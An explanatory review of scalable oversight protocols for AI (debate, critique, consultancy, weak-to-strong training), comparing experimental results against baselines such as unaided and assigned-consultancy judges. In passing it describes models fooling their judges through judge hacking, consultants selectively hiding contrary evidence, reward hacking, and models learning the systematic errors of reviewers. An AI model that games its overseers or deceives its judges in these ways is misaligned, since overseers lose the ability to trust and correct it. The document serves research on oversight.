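# What counts as success for an AI oversight protocol, and which baselines it must beat

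## Oversight protocols and how they are tested

An oversight protocol is a procedure by which a weaker judge (a person or a smaller model), often with AI help, evaluates or rewards a stronger AI model. The best-known protocols are debate, in which two models argue before the judge, and critique, in which a model points out flaws in a piece of work. Both belong to the field of scalable oversight, which *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines as the ability to supervise models reliably, through labels, rewards or critiques, even after the models reach human-level performance. Researchers have run experiments on such protocols since 2018 but have not agreed on what a protocol must beat to count as successful.

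### Work the judge cannot fully check

A standard way to shape a chat model is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People score or rank the model's outputs, a second model learns to predict those scores, and further training pushes the first model towards outputs with high predicted scores. RLHF therefore depends on people being able to tell good work from bad. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) describes a model that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code, where no human reviewer could reliably say whether the program does what the user wanted or is safe to run. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) points out that when reviewers cannot tell true outputs from false ones, RLHF trains a model to sound truthful rather than to be truthful.

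Random mistakes by reviewers do limited harm, since they tend to cancel out over many examples. Systematic mistakes are worse because a model can learn them. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, describe "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which lack clear success criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Their examples include judging what a body of experiments implies about the safety of a future model, but not checking a mathematical proof. They argue that training for human approval concentrates a model's remaining errors among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. They do not measure this effect, and they accept that many of the errors current models make are still relatively easy to spot.

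### How the protocols work

Critique is the simplest form of help. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained models to describe flaws in answers to questions. In one of their examples, a summary places a story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique is that the setting is a video game. The evaluator only has to check that point against the text. The method rests on the assumption that checking a flaw is easier than finding it. Critics can also make flaws up, and McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, warn that invented bugs could lead reviewers into mistakes they would otherwise have avoided.

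A critique can be wrong in ways the judge misses, and debate is meant to address this. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed a zero-sum game in which two models see a question, each state an answer, and then take turns making short statements until they reach a limit. The judge then picks a winner. Suppose the question is where to go on holiday, and the models are Alice and Bob. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge sees only the single line of argument that the two opponents chose to contest, not every consideration about every destination. The method depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, and whether this holds in a given setting is, according to the paper, an empirical question.

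They also offered a mathematical reason for hope. Let H be a judge that can only run quick checks (formally, a polynomial-time algorithm), q the question, x a statement by Alice and y a reply by Bob. Alice wins a two-step debate if

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1,

that is, if she can find some statement that survives every possible reply. Each further round adds another "there exists" or "for all". With a number of rounds that grows polynomially with the size of the question, and with perfect play on both sides, the same limited judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory and any amount of time. Without debaters, the judge could answer only problems in the much narrower class P. Irving and colleagues call this an analogy. Real judges misread arguments, and real models do not play perfectly.

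In most later experiments, researchers assign one debater the right answer to defend and the other a wrong one. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) uses a looser form in which one model proposes its own solution, a second agrees or disagrees with it, and the judge rules on whether the solution is correct.

In consultancy, a single strong model argues for an answer without an opponent, and in many versions the judge may question it. Michael and colleagues introduced it as a baseline for debate to beat. They assigned the consultant the wrong answer half the time, a setup called assigned consultancy. They meant this as a worst case of RLHF, with one persuasive expert, no one to contradict it and no guarantee of honesty. In open consultancy, the model argues for the answer it chose itself, which is closer to how people use a chatbot.

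Weak-to-strong training gives the judge no help. Burns and colleagues trained a small model on correct answers and used it to label new examples. They then trained a much larger model on those labels, including the wrong ones. The large model could learn to copy the mistakes, but the hope is that it already knows how to do the task and that imperfect labels are enough to make it use that knowledge. For comparison, they trained another copy of the large model on the correct labels.

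Several of these arrangements also serve as baselines for one another, and small differences in what the judge sees matter a lot.

| Condition | What the judge has to go on |
|---|---|
| Unaided judge | The question and any answer options, with no help from the strong model |
| Answer-only judging | The question and a proposed answer, with no further argument |
| Assigned consultancy | One strong model arguing for an answer the researchers gave it, wrong half the time |
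| Open consultancy | One strong model arguing for the answer it chose |
| Debate | Two strong models arguing against each other |

### The standard experiment

Researchers can score a protocol only on questions with known answers, so they hide those answers from the judge and make sure the judge is at a disadvantage to the strong model. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel et al., 2024) took 128 questions from each of nine datasets and reduced each question to one right and one wrong option. Gemini 1.5 Pro then debated or acted as a consultant before judges that included much weaker models. A judge's score was the share of questions it answered correctly.

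The judge's disadvantage can take two forms. One is an information gap, where the strong model has seen material that the judge has not. Michael and colleagues let their debaters read a science-fiction story of roughly 6,000 tokens (word fragments), while the judge saw only the arguments and short verified quotations. General knowledge was almost useless because the stories were fiction, and in 91% of debates the judge began by giving each answer a probability between 45% and 55%. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used the same kind of task with AI debaters. It took a judge with no help as the floor and a judge who could read the whole story as the ceiling.

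Withholding the story from the judge is a clean design, but an odd model of future oversight. The judge could close the gap by reading the story, whereas most people could not follow an argument beyond their ability however much they read. In a capability-gap design, the judge and the strong model see the same material, but the strong model is better at the task. Researchers then have to show that the gap exists, and its size varies a great deal. Elasky and colleagues do this by reporting how often each model solves the problems alone. On abstract grid puzzles, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 62.5% and its judge, Gemini 3 Flash, solved 12.5%. For one of their coding pairs, the figures were 73.7% and 65.2%. Success across that 8.5-point gap would be weak evidence that a protocol works for superhuman models.

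Judges also bring their own knowledge and prejudices, so a judge who scores 80% after a debate may have scored 80% before it. To account for this, Kenton and colleagues (2024) included a separate condition in which the judge model answered the questions without help. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues instead recorded what each judge believed before and after the argument, on ten scientific and technological topics that few lay people know well. They set up the experiment so that about half the judges started with a false general belief about the topic, which let them count the judges whose views debate made worse as well as those it corrected.

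Only the researchers use the known answers, or ground truth. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a model on mathematics problems with rewards from a weaker AI judge. They used the reference answers only to measure the results and to train one comparison model. They reason that a developer who had correct labels would train on them directly and not need a judge. The drawback of this design is that almost all the evidence comes from tasks with checkable answers, while the protocols are meant for tasks without them. Elasky and colleagues, who worked on code and logic puzzles, explicitly call transfer to fuzzier tasks a hypothesis.

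Sandwiching tests oversight on harder tasks while keeping a reliable way to check the results. Ajeya Cotra proposed it in 2021, and Bowman and colleagues turned it into a research programme. The experimenter picks a task on which a model is more capable than one group of people and less capable than another. In their medical example, people with no medical training try to get reliable advice from the model by prompting it, training it or using a protocol, without consulting a clinician or the medical literature. They stop when they are satisfied that they have succeeded. Experts join only then, to compare the result with what the same model does under expert supervision. If the non-experts' confidence was misplaced, the experimenters revise the method and try again. The aim is a method that works the first time, because no expert could provide the final check on a model more capable than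 all of them.

The full version is expensive. Bowman and colleagues themselves used existing answer keys instead of experts, and let participants chat with a model but not retrain it. Their experiment mainly showed that people with an unreliable assistant can do better than either the people or the assistant alone. Most of the debate experiments simplify in the same way, and many also replace the non-experts with a small model.

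### Helping a judge decide and training a model

*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) distinguishes two things people want from a protocol. One is a check that catches a model's false statements during use, and the other is a training method that makes honesty the model's best policy.

The first is the position of someone who must decide whether to accept a model's answer. As *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes, that person usually faces one model and no opponent, so the situation is a kind of consultancy. Because the model is fixed, the natural test is whether the person decides correctly more often with the protocol than without it, without taking too much extra time.

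In training, the judge's verdicts become rewards or labels, and the model changes in response to them. Debate was originally meant for this use. Irving and colleagues note that once training is over, the model can simply state its answer without running the debate. Success then depends on proposer accuracy, which is how often that answer is right. The judge's accuracy before training is only indirect evidence of proposer accuracy, because a model under training may find arguments that fool this particular judge, a failure known as judge hacking. A judge that was accurate at the start of training may therefore be inaccurate by the end. Some of the judge's errors also do more harm than others. Elasky and colleagues observe that approving a wrong answer teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while rejecting a right one only withholds a reward.

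Most published experiments measure the judge's accuracy without training any models. In 2024 Kenton and colleagues called their own results a proxy, since the theory predicts accurate supervision only for debaters already trained to convergence on the judge's signal. In his talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael said that experiments had shown the supervisor could become more accurate, but the field wanted a more accurate model.

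### One result, several verdicts

Take an invented test of 1,000 questions with two possible answers each. The unaided judge gets 600 right, or 60%. With the protocol, the same judge gets 750 right, or 75%. The strong model answering by itself gets 850, or 85%. The protocol beats the judge by 15 points and loses to the strong model by 10. With the unaided judge as the floor and the strong model as the ceiling, it recovers

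(75 − 60) / (85 − 60) = 15 / 25 = 60%

of the gap. Studies of weak-to-strong training use the same fraction under the name performance gap recovered (PGR), with a ceiling that comes from training on correct labels.

Whether the judge's 15-point gain counts as a success depends first on the alternative. Suppose the judge would have scored 74% after seeing only the strong model's answer, without the argument. Then the argument added one point, and the other 14 came from seeing the answer. Someone who trusts the strong model would do better to skip the judge and accept the model's answers, which are right 85% of the time. But the model achieves that accuracy when it is trying to answer correctly, and people want oversight largely because they cannot be sure that it is.

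Training against a judge with 75% accuracy could favor either right or wrong answers. The strong model is wrong on 150 of the 1,000 questions. If the judge rejects 100 of those wrong answers and accepts 650 of the 850 right ones, it is correct 750 times. It then approves 76% of right answers and 33% of wrong ones, so training rewards the model for being right. If the judge instead accepts all 150 wrong answers and 750 of the right ones, it is still correct 750 times, but it approves every wrong answer and only 88% of right ones. A judge that accepts everything would score 85% and provide no training signal, a case that Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues use to argue against judge accuracy as a measure.

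So to interpret a figure like 75%, we need to know which alternative the protocol has to beat, and whether a person will act on the verdicts or a model will be trained on them.

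## Beating the judge who works alone

The most basic test compares a judge with and without the strong model's help. If A₁ is the judge's accuracy with the protocol and A₀ is the same judge's accuracy on the same questions without the strong model, then

gain = A₁ − A₀

and the protocol passes if the gain is reliably above zero.

It is reasonable to require, at a minimum, that a protocol beat the judge working alone. A debate takes model calls and reading time, which are wasted if the judge would have done as well without it. It can also make the judge less accurate, because a strong model can talk people out of correct answers. Kenton and colleagues treat direct question answering as a baseline that any oversight protocol should ideally improve on, rather than as a protocol itself. The requirement is still weak, since a protocol that raises a judge's accuracy from 50% to 55% meets it even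 though the judge is wrong almost half the time.

### What "alone" has to hold equal

Ideally the two conditions differ only in the strong model's help. In practice they often differ in other ways too.

Adding a debate sometimes changes the judge's task. On a question with two options, the judge picks one with or without a debate. On an open-ended problem, however, a lone judge has to produce a solution, while the judge of a debate only has to decide whether someone else's solution is correct. On the grid puzzles used by Elasky and colleagues, a judge that approved every answer from the strong model would be right about 62.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% if it solved the puzzles itself. That would be an apparent gain of 50 points without any judging. Elasky and colleagues therefore use the solo score only to show how hard the tasks are. Their closest equivalent to a lone judge is answer-only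 judging, which already includes some help from the strong model.

It is hard to match the time that judges spend with and without the protocol. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, asked people to judge claims about COVID-19 true or false, both before and after a debate or a consultancy. The average task took about 11 minutes. Someone who spent those minutes with a search engine might also have improved, and a before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of the debate or consultancy from the effect of the extra time.

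Tools raise a similar problem. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues ran debates on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, in which the debaters could use a tool and the judge could not. This is a reasonable stand-in for an advantage that people will never share. But if the judge could have the tool too, the fair baseline is a judge who has it.

With model judges, the comparison should also account for the reasoning budget. In the main experiments by Kenton and colleagues, the debaters reasoned privately before each argument, while the judge answered immediately. When the researchers let judges reason step by step first, accuracy fell or did not change significantly. They suspect that weaker judges then trusted their own reasoning over the debaters' better arguments. A debate also uses several model calls per question. Kenton and colleagues cite a 2023 result by Huang and colleagues, in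 which models that debated reasoning problems with each other did no better than a majority vote over the same number of answers. By that standard, the lone judge should answer each question several times, with the majority answer counted.

The most important difference between baselines is whether the judge can read the source text. Kenton and colleagues included a condition in which the judge read the article under debate, and every judge model, even the weakest, did best in that condition. The same debate can therefore look successful compared with a judge who lacks the text but not compared with one who has it.

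### Stories the judge has not read

A protocol can easily beat a judge who works alone if that judge cannot see the text. Khan and colleagues found that people who could not see the story answered 60% of questions correctly without help and 88% with debate. Model judges improved from 48% to 76%. Guessing between two options would give about 50%, so almost any relevant information would have helped the model judges.

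Suppose a judge knows nothing about a story, and 40% of the questions can each be settled by one short quotation. The judge gets those right and guesses on the rest, scoring 40 + 30 = 70%. That is 20 points better than guessing on every question, and the judge did not have to follow an argument or spot a flaw in one. Something like this may have happened in one of Khan and colleagues' comparisons, where, as Kenton and colleagues point out, verified quotations alone helped judges more than quotations combined with arguments. More rounds of debate did not help, which suggests that rebuttals added little. The experiment shows that opposing debaters bring up useful evidence and that judges can use it, but it is weaker evidence that judges can assess reasoning they could not have produced themselves.

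Two earlier experiments gave judges the text and found no benefit from debate. *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) used stories of about 5,000 words. Fourteen hired writers argued for a right or a wrong answer in at most 500 characters, with one to three quotations, and earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer. The 194 judges could open the whole story but had only 90 seconds to use it in each of the three conditions: the story alone, the story with the quotations, and the story with the quotations and arguments.

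On about half the questions, the wrong option was tempting both to hurried readers and to people who had read everything. On those questions, judges scored 68.0% with the story alone, 73.3% with quotations and 71.7% with quotations and arguments. The three conditions ranked in the same order on the remaining questions. Judges given both quotations and arguments therefore did better than judges with the story alone, but the arguments seem to have added nothing. In a follow-up survey, about a quarter of the judges said they had mistrusted the arguments and ignored them.

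One possible reason was that the writers never answered each other. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) added a round of counter-arguments, allowed judges five minutes per verdict and kept only the better half of 32 trial judges. Judges who saw the story and quotations but no arguments were right 74.8% of the time, wrong 17.1% of the time, and abstained otherwise. With arguments they were right 72.8% of the time, and with counter-arguments as well, 72.2%. Neither had a statistically significant effect. When the researchers changed the payments so that abstaining paid better unless judges were at least 75% sure, they were wrong 13% to 14% of the time with or without arguments.

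These results are compatible with the large gains Khan and colleagues reported. The lone judge in the two-turn experiment had the story and well-chosen quotations, which is most of what a debate gave the judges in the later study. The debaters also differed, since Khan and colleagues used models selected for persuasiveness and the earlier arguments were only a few sentences long. The baseline may therefore not explain the whole difference in results.

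### When everyone sees the same material

Kenton and colleagues tested both situations with the same debaters. Three of their nine datasets came with an article that only the debaters could read. Five others, covering general knowledge, science, mathematics and logic, had no article, and the ninth combined text with images. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued over three rounds, choosing the most persuasive of four drafts each time, and the judges were four models of different strength. The table compares debate with a judge who answered directly, without an article. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least that large if debate had no effect.

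| Judge | Only the debaters have an article | Text tasks without an article |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B, the weakest | No better than answering directly | Debate worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Debate better | Debate better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Debate better | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, the debaters' own model | Debate better | Debate worse |

On the image tasks, which only Gemini 1.5 Pro could judge, the difference was not significant (p = 0.11). Debate did beat assigned consultancy on both kinds of text task, so a researcher who used only that baseline would have reported success on both.

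Kenton and colleagues consider the two middle judges the most informative for tasks without an article, because Gemma 7B was probably too weak to follow the arguments and Gemini 1.5 Pro was no weaker than the debaters. They conclude that debate had little or no benefit on these tasks. Even that may overstate the benefit, because one result at p = 0.037 among this many comparisons could easily be chance.

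Kenton and colleagues read 12 debates about logic puzzles in which Gemini 1.5 Pro, as judge, had chosen the wrong answer. In 11 of them the judge had made a logical error, and the losing debater had often correctly identified the flaw in the other side's argument. The researchers suggest that the judge erred partly because developers fine-tune models to answer questions and rarely to judge debates. If so, some training in judging might produce the missing gain.

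*Inference-Only Debate Experiments Using Math Problems* (Panickssery, Sudhir and Kaunismaa, 2024) found much the same on GSM8K. It used 100 generated wrong answers, with worked solutions, to create two-option questions. Seven models made one-turn arguments before four judges, ranging from Llama2-7B to GPT-4o. Debate did not consistently beat a judge given no arguments, and it beat consultancy only slightly. More persuasive debaters did not make the judge more accurate, although they had in Khan and colleagues' story experiments. Some pairings were not a fair test of oversight, because a judge such as GPT-4o had little to learn from a weaker debater such as Llama2-7B.

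Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, turn that last point into a theorem. They assume that a model's accuracy rises with its capability, κ. Suppose that consulting two advisers never lowers the judge's accuracy, whatever form their discussion takes, and that at least one form raises it. Then

κ_judge < max(κ₁, κ₂),

which means that at least one adviser must be more capable than the judge. The condition is necessary but not sufficient, and their own experiments show how far apart the two can be. On three sets of expert-level questions, with judges weaker than the debaters, standard debate produced an average accuracy of 49.2%. Their setup covers questions on which the two advisers start with different answers and one of them is right, so picking between the two at random would score 50%. A method in which the advisers could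 change their minds and look for the source of their disagreement reached 62.1%. Jiang and colleagues assume that the advisers are broadly honest and reason reliably, and they accept that both methods are vulnerable if a model sets out to deceive.

They conclude that an information gap is a poor proxy for a capability gap. The kind of capability gap also matters. In all five of Elasky and colleagues' pairings, the debater solved more problems than the judge, but debate improved on open consultancy in only three. In those three, the critic was better at telling right answers from wrong ones than a judge who saw only the answer. In the other two, critic and judge were about equally good at this, and debate made no difference.

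### The judge's first answer as the baseline

A judge's own first answer can also serve as the baseline, and the gain then splits into errors corrected and right answers spoiled. Let c be the share of wrong first answers that judges correct, and h the share of right first answers that they abandon. Then

gain = c(1 − A₀) − hA₀.

Rahman and colleagues used this design on 121 claims about COVID-19. They screened 650 people and chose 68 as judges, half with mainstream views of the pandemic and half with sceptical ones. GPT-4o, which had access to reference sources, argued both sides in the debates and a randomly assigned side in the consultancies. The judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% over 448 debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% over 448 consultancies. Rahman and colleagues report an advantage of about 10 points for debate over consultancy, but the gain over the judges' own first answers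 was 6.9 points.

Among judges with mainstream views, debate did better than consultancy mainly because it led fewer of them to abandon right answers. The published percentages imply that debate corrected about 43% of their wrong first answers and consultancy about 42%. But debate turned only 13% of their right answers into wrong ones, while consultancy did this to 36%. Starting from about 64%, their accuracy therefore rose 6.9 points with debate and fell 7.5 points with consultancy.

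Under the formula, the result also depends heavily on the judge's starting accuracy. If c stayed at 43% and h at 13%, a judge who began at 50% would gain about 15 points, one who began at 76% would gain nothing, and one who began at 90% would lose nearly 8. These figures are not predictions, because real judges who start at 90% would probably be harder to mislead. Still, a judge who starts at 90% has few errors to correct and many right answers to lose, and even a perfect protocol could add only 10 points.

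The judges' general outlook on the pandemic made little difference to their starting accuracy. Sceptics began the debates at 62.0% and mainstream judges at 64.2%, and both groups gained about 7 points. Apparently a sceptical outlook was not much of a guide to whether a specific claim was true.

Carro and colleagues designed their questions so that general beliefs would matter more. One of their ten topics is supersonic passenger aircraft. Someone who thinks such aircraft never existed is also likely to choose the false statement about American policy towards them in the 1970s. Participants chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each person judged only one debate, so nothing could carry over from earlier ones.

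Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate (p = 0.028) and went from 51.25% to 48.75% with consultancy, a change well within chance. The 16-point gain is hard to interpret because the debate group started below 50%, so guessing at random after the debate would have raised its accuracy by nearly 9 points. The consultancy group happened to start 10 points higher and had fewer errors to correct. The judges' final accuracy is a more stable measure than the gain. In a second debate condition, where the question after the debate concerned a different part of the same topic, accuracy went from 50.6% to 58.4%. Final accuracy was almost the same as in the first debate condition, but the gain was half as large and not statistically significant.

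### What balancing beliefs does to the starting point

Carro and colleagues ran the same debates with models as judges, first without telling them what to believe. All five proprietary models did well before hearing any argument, probably because they had learned the relevant facts in training. The researchers then instructed each model to hold the true general belief in half the runs and the false one in the other half. The table shows accuracy before and after debate, and asterisks mark statistically significant changes.

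| Judge | No assigned belief | True and false beliefs, half each |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% → 90.4%* | 51.5% → 52.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% → 79.0% | 52.3% → 50.8% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% → 84.9% | 53.8% → 60.9%* |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% → 91.3% | 50.3% → 60.1%* |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% → 96.0% | 52.5% → 53.8% |

Without assigned beliefs, only GPT-5.2 clearly gained. Claude Sonnet 4 fell by slightly more than GPT-5.2 gained, but the fall just missed significance (p = 0.068). Gemini 3 Flash started so high that it could gain at most about 7 points. But Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, had room to improve on its initial 72.3% and instead fell to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues tentatively suggest that debate works best when the judge is weaker than the debaters but not too weak, which the results from Kenton and colleagues also seemed to show. Carro and colleagues' human judges fit this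 less well, because they benefited even though the gap between them and the debaters was presumably the largest.

Balancing the beliefs almost automatically pulls the starting accuracy towards 50%. Claude Sonnet 4 began at 91.4% with the true belief and 13.1% with the false one, for an average of 52.3%. This makes room for improvement, but it also changes which models seem to benefit. GPT-5.2's gain disappears, while Gemini 2.5 Pro goes from no effect to a gain of almost 10 points.

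Even with that rise, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 60.1% after the debate, compared with 91.8% when it worked alone and had not been told to believe something false. The rise is not evidence that debate makes it a better judge. It was told to answer from the assigned point of view, but to revise that view if the debate gave strong enough reasons. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that these two instructions may conflict, so part of the gain could reflect how readily a model drops an assigned role.

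People come with their own beliefs, so the human experiment avoids this problem. But the researchers still chose a half-and-half sample, and the mix of beliefs can determine whether debate shows an average gain or a loss. With Claude Sonnet 4, debate raised accuracy by 2 points for judges assigned the true belief and lowered it by 5 for those assigned the false one. With equal numbers of each, the average is a loss of 1.5 points. If nine judges in ten had started with the true belief, the same debates would have produced an average gain of 1.3.

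## Beating an adviser assigned a side at random

A judge who has not read the story is easy to beat, so researchers who test debate on stories usually also compare it with assigned consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an answer picked at random. Khan and colleagues recommend this baseline when the debaters have information that the judge lacks, and the judge's unaided performance when the debaters are simply more capable.

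Michael and colleagues assigned the adviser's side at random for two reasons. They wanted to imitate the worst case of training on human feedback by having some advisers defend false answers, which produces dishonest arguments. They also wanted the judge to start from the same position as in a debate, where each answer has a 50% chance of being right.

The consultancy experiments assigned the adviser the correct answer 50% of the time because a judge could score well just by deferring to an adviser who is usually right. One of the researchers behind the experiments gave this reason in a reply to Roger's *Open consultancy* (2024), a post in favour of letting the adviser choose its own answer. The researcher defended random assignment only as a way to compare methods, and would not use it to answer questions in practice.

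### How the score works

Let p be the probability that the adviser argues for the right answer. Let a_T be the judge's accuracy when the adviser argues for the truth, and a_F the judge's accuracy when the adviser argues for a falsehood. Then

accuracy = p × a_T + (1 − p) × a_F, with p = 1/2.

Suppose the judge is right 95% of the time when the adviser argues for the truth and 30% when it argues for a falsehood. The judge's score is 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 62.5%. This judge sides with the adviser in 95% of the true cases and 70% of the false ones, or 82.5% overall. A judge who always agreed with the adviser would score 50%.

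A judge who agrees too readily therefore cannot score well, whatever the adviser does. If w is the share of cases in which the judge sides with the adviser, the formula becomes

accuracy = a_T + 0.5 − w,

and since a_T is at most 1, accuracy is at most 1.5 − w. At 90% agreement the limit is 60%. A low score in assigned consultancy can thus reflect a gullible judge as much as a deceptive adviser. *Confirmation bias* (2025) counts consultancy among the setups that can induce automation bias, a tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's advice.

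### Experiments with people and models as advisers

Michael and colleagues recruited 19 people to debate, advise and judge, including 12 members of New York University's debate team. They also tried GPT-4 as debater and consultant, always with human judges. A debater could write 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of verified quotation. A consultant could write twice as much, so that judges saw about as much text per round as in a debate. Judges could ask questions and decided when to stop.

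| Who argues | Debate | Assigned consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| People | 84% | 74% |
| GPT-4 | 78% | 80% |

The difference between human debate and human consultancy was significant (p = 0.04), but the difference between the two GPT-4 conditions was not. The formula helps explain why. Human consultants who argued for the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time, so a_F was 60%, and the overall score of 74% implies that a_T was about 88%. With GPT-4 the order was reversed, and judges were right 87% of the time when it argued for a falsehood and 74% of the time when it argued for the truth. Assigned consultancy is a worst case only if the adviser can deceive the judge, and GPT-4 lied too badly to do so most of the time.

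The human result comes from 154 debates and 96 consultancies, which the researchers collected under different conditions. They began with debates in February 2023, developed the consultancy baseline only in June, and had a changing group of participants. They ran partial checks for the effects of these differences, but with a p-value of 0.04, even a small remaining bias could be enough to make the result statistically insignificant.

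Michael and colleagues also scored each judge by the base-2 logarithm of the probability the judge gave to the right answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round. A judge who ignored the arguments, gave each answer 50% and stopped at once would have scored −1. Judges averaged −0.89 in human debates and −1.24 in human consultancies, and both GPT-4 conditions fell between −1 and −1.24. Judges of human consultancies were right three times in four but still scored below −1 because of the deductions for extra rounds and the heavy penalty for confident mistakes.

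Khan and colleagues found a clearer advantage with AI debaters. They used GPT-4-Turbo as debater and consultant, had it draft 16 versions of each argument, and kept the version that another copy of the model rated most persuasive. Both protocols ran for three rounds, with a transcript of at most 900 words.

| Judge | Unaided | Assigned consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
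| Models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

In the main human test, 21 judges gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions. Debate beat consultancy both when judges read a finished transcript (p = 0.001) and when they could question the models (p = 0.048). The unaided human score comes from a separate set of 24 questions, so comparisons with it are less exact. Michael told Quanta Magazine that Khan's team had got the models "good enough at debating that you could start to see some results".

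Assigned consultancy gave human judges 18 of the 28 points that debate added to their unaided score, but it gave model judges only 6. Differences between the judges probably explain much of this gap. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) points out that Khan and colleagues' GPT-4-Turbo judge agreed with the strongest consultants more than 90% of the time, which by itself limits its accuracy with those consultants to 60%.

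Khan and colleagues read every transcript on which a human judge had chosen the wrong answer. In 74% of the consultancies among these, the judge had failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. The consultant quoted whatever seemed to support its answer and avoided passages that would have refuted it. The judge could not tell whether the story contained no contrary evidence or the consultant was hiding it. In debates, the most common problem was the honest debater's poor choice of quotations, which contributed to 67% of mistakes.

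### More persuasive advisers

Debate and consultancy also responded differently when the models became more persuasive. Khan and colleagues ran a tournament among 20 debaters and gave each an Elo rating, as in chess. They then had each debater argue against a copy of itself, and the judge found the right answer more often when the debater's rating was higher. With consultants, the judge was less accurate when the consultant was more persuasive.

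Developers had already trained these models to be helpful and honest, so the models argued well for true answers from the start. Khan and colleagues suggest that selecting for persuasiveness therefore mainly improved the arguments for false answers. In the formula, a_T had little room to rise, and a_F fell. In a debate, selection improves both debaters, and in these experiments the one with the right answer gained more.

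When Khan and colleagues took a majority vote over several verdicts from the same model judge, accuracy rose by about 4 points in debate and fell by up to half a point in consultancy. Voting removes random mistakes but not mistakes repeated across verdicts, so the judge's errors in consultancy seem to have been largely systematic.

If the trend held for stronger models, it would matter more than a 10-point lead today, because it would mean debate improves as models do. The evidence for it is weaker outside story questions. Kenton and colleagues found that stronger debaters raised accuracy only slightly, and mainly on tasks based on an article the judge could not read. Choosing the best of four arguments made their debaters more persuasive but did not make the judge significantly more accurate. Panickssery and colleagues found no such trend on maths problems.

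### Does the judge only need to hear both sides?

In these experiments one debater always defends the right answer, so the judge of a debate always sees a case for it, while the judge of an assigned consultancy sees one only half the time. Debate could therefore beat consultancy even if the debaters ignored each other. Kenton and colleagues call consultancy a weak baseline for this reason, and Roger compares it to a one-round debate with one side removed at random. According to Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues, the usual result shows only that always hearing both sides is better than hearing only the wrong side half the time. Doubling the consultant's word limit does not give the judge the missing side, because all the extra words support the same answer.

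An invented example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose that for 60% of questions the story contains a quotation that settles the answer, and that whoever argues for the right answer always finds it. A judge who sees no decisive quotation guesses. In a debate, the judge gets the 60% right and half of the remaining 40%, for a score of 80%. In consultancy, the judge also scores 80% when the adviser argues for the truth, but only 50% when the adviser argues for a falsehood. The average is 65%, which is 15 points below debate even if the debaters never rebut each other.

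The judge in this example could close the gap by rejecting every answer that came without a decisive quotation. It would then be right in 60% of the cases where the adviser argued for the truth and in all of the others, which again averages 80%. Real judges find this harder, since they do not know what evidence to expect. Still, the example shows that the size of debate's lead depends on how well the judge reasons about what an adviser leaves out.

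Supporters of the baseline can answer that oversight matters most when the adviser is wrong or dishonest. Someone who asks a chatbot a question usually hears only one side, so if the chatbot is wrong, that person's chance of finding the truth is a_F, even if average accuracy is high. On this view, the purpose of debate is to supply the missing side, so it is no objection that most of debate's advantage comes from doing so.

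Khan goes further in a reply to Roger's post, saying he could write a plausible argument that the square root of 3 is rational and another that it is irrational. A non-expert might accept either one if they read it alone, but would have to choose after reading both. He therefore credits the comparison between arguments, and does not expect true arguments to be more convincing by themselves.

Both replies justify giving the judge two sides, but neither shows that the sides need to debate. Researchers could collect one argument for each answer and give the judge both. Roger accepts assigned consultancy as a "debugging baseline" for people who want to understand how debate works. He thinks people who want the best way to use an untrusted expert should compare debate with the best available alternative.

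A protocol can beat assigned consultancy without helping the judge, because consultancy can leave the judge worse off than having no adviser. In the maths experiment by Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues, consultancy favoured true answers less than the judge's unaided opinion did. Rahman and colleagues found that human judges became slightly less accurate after a consultancy, which also tended to make them more confident whether or not they were right.

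### Two advisers who do not answer each other

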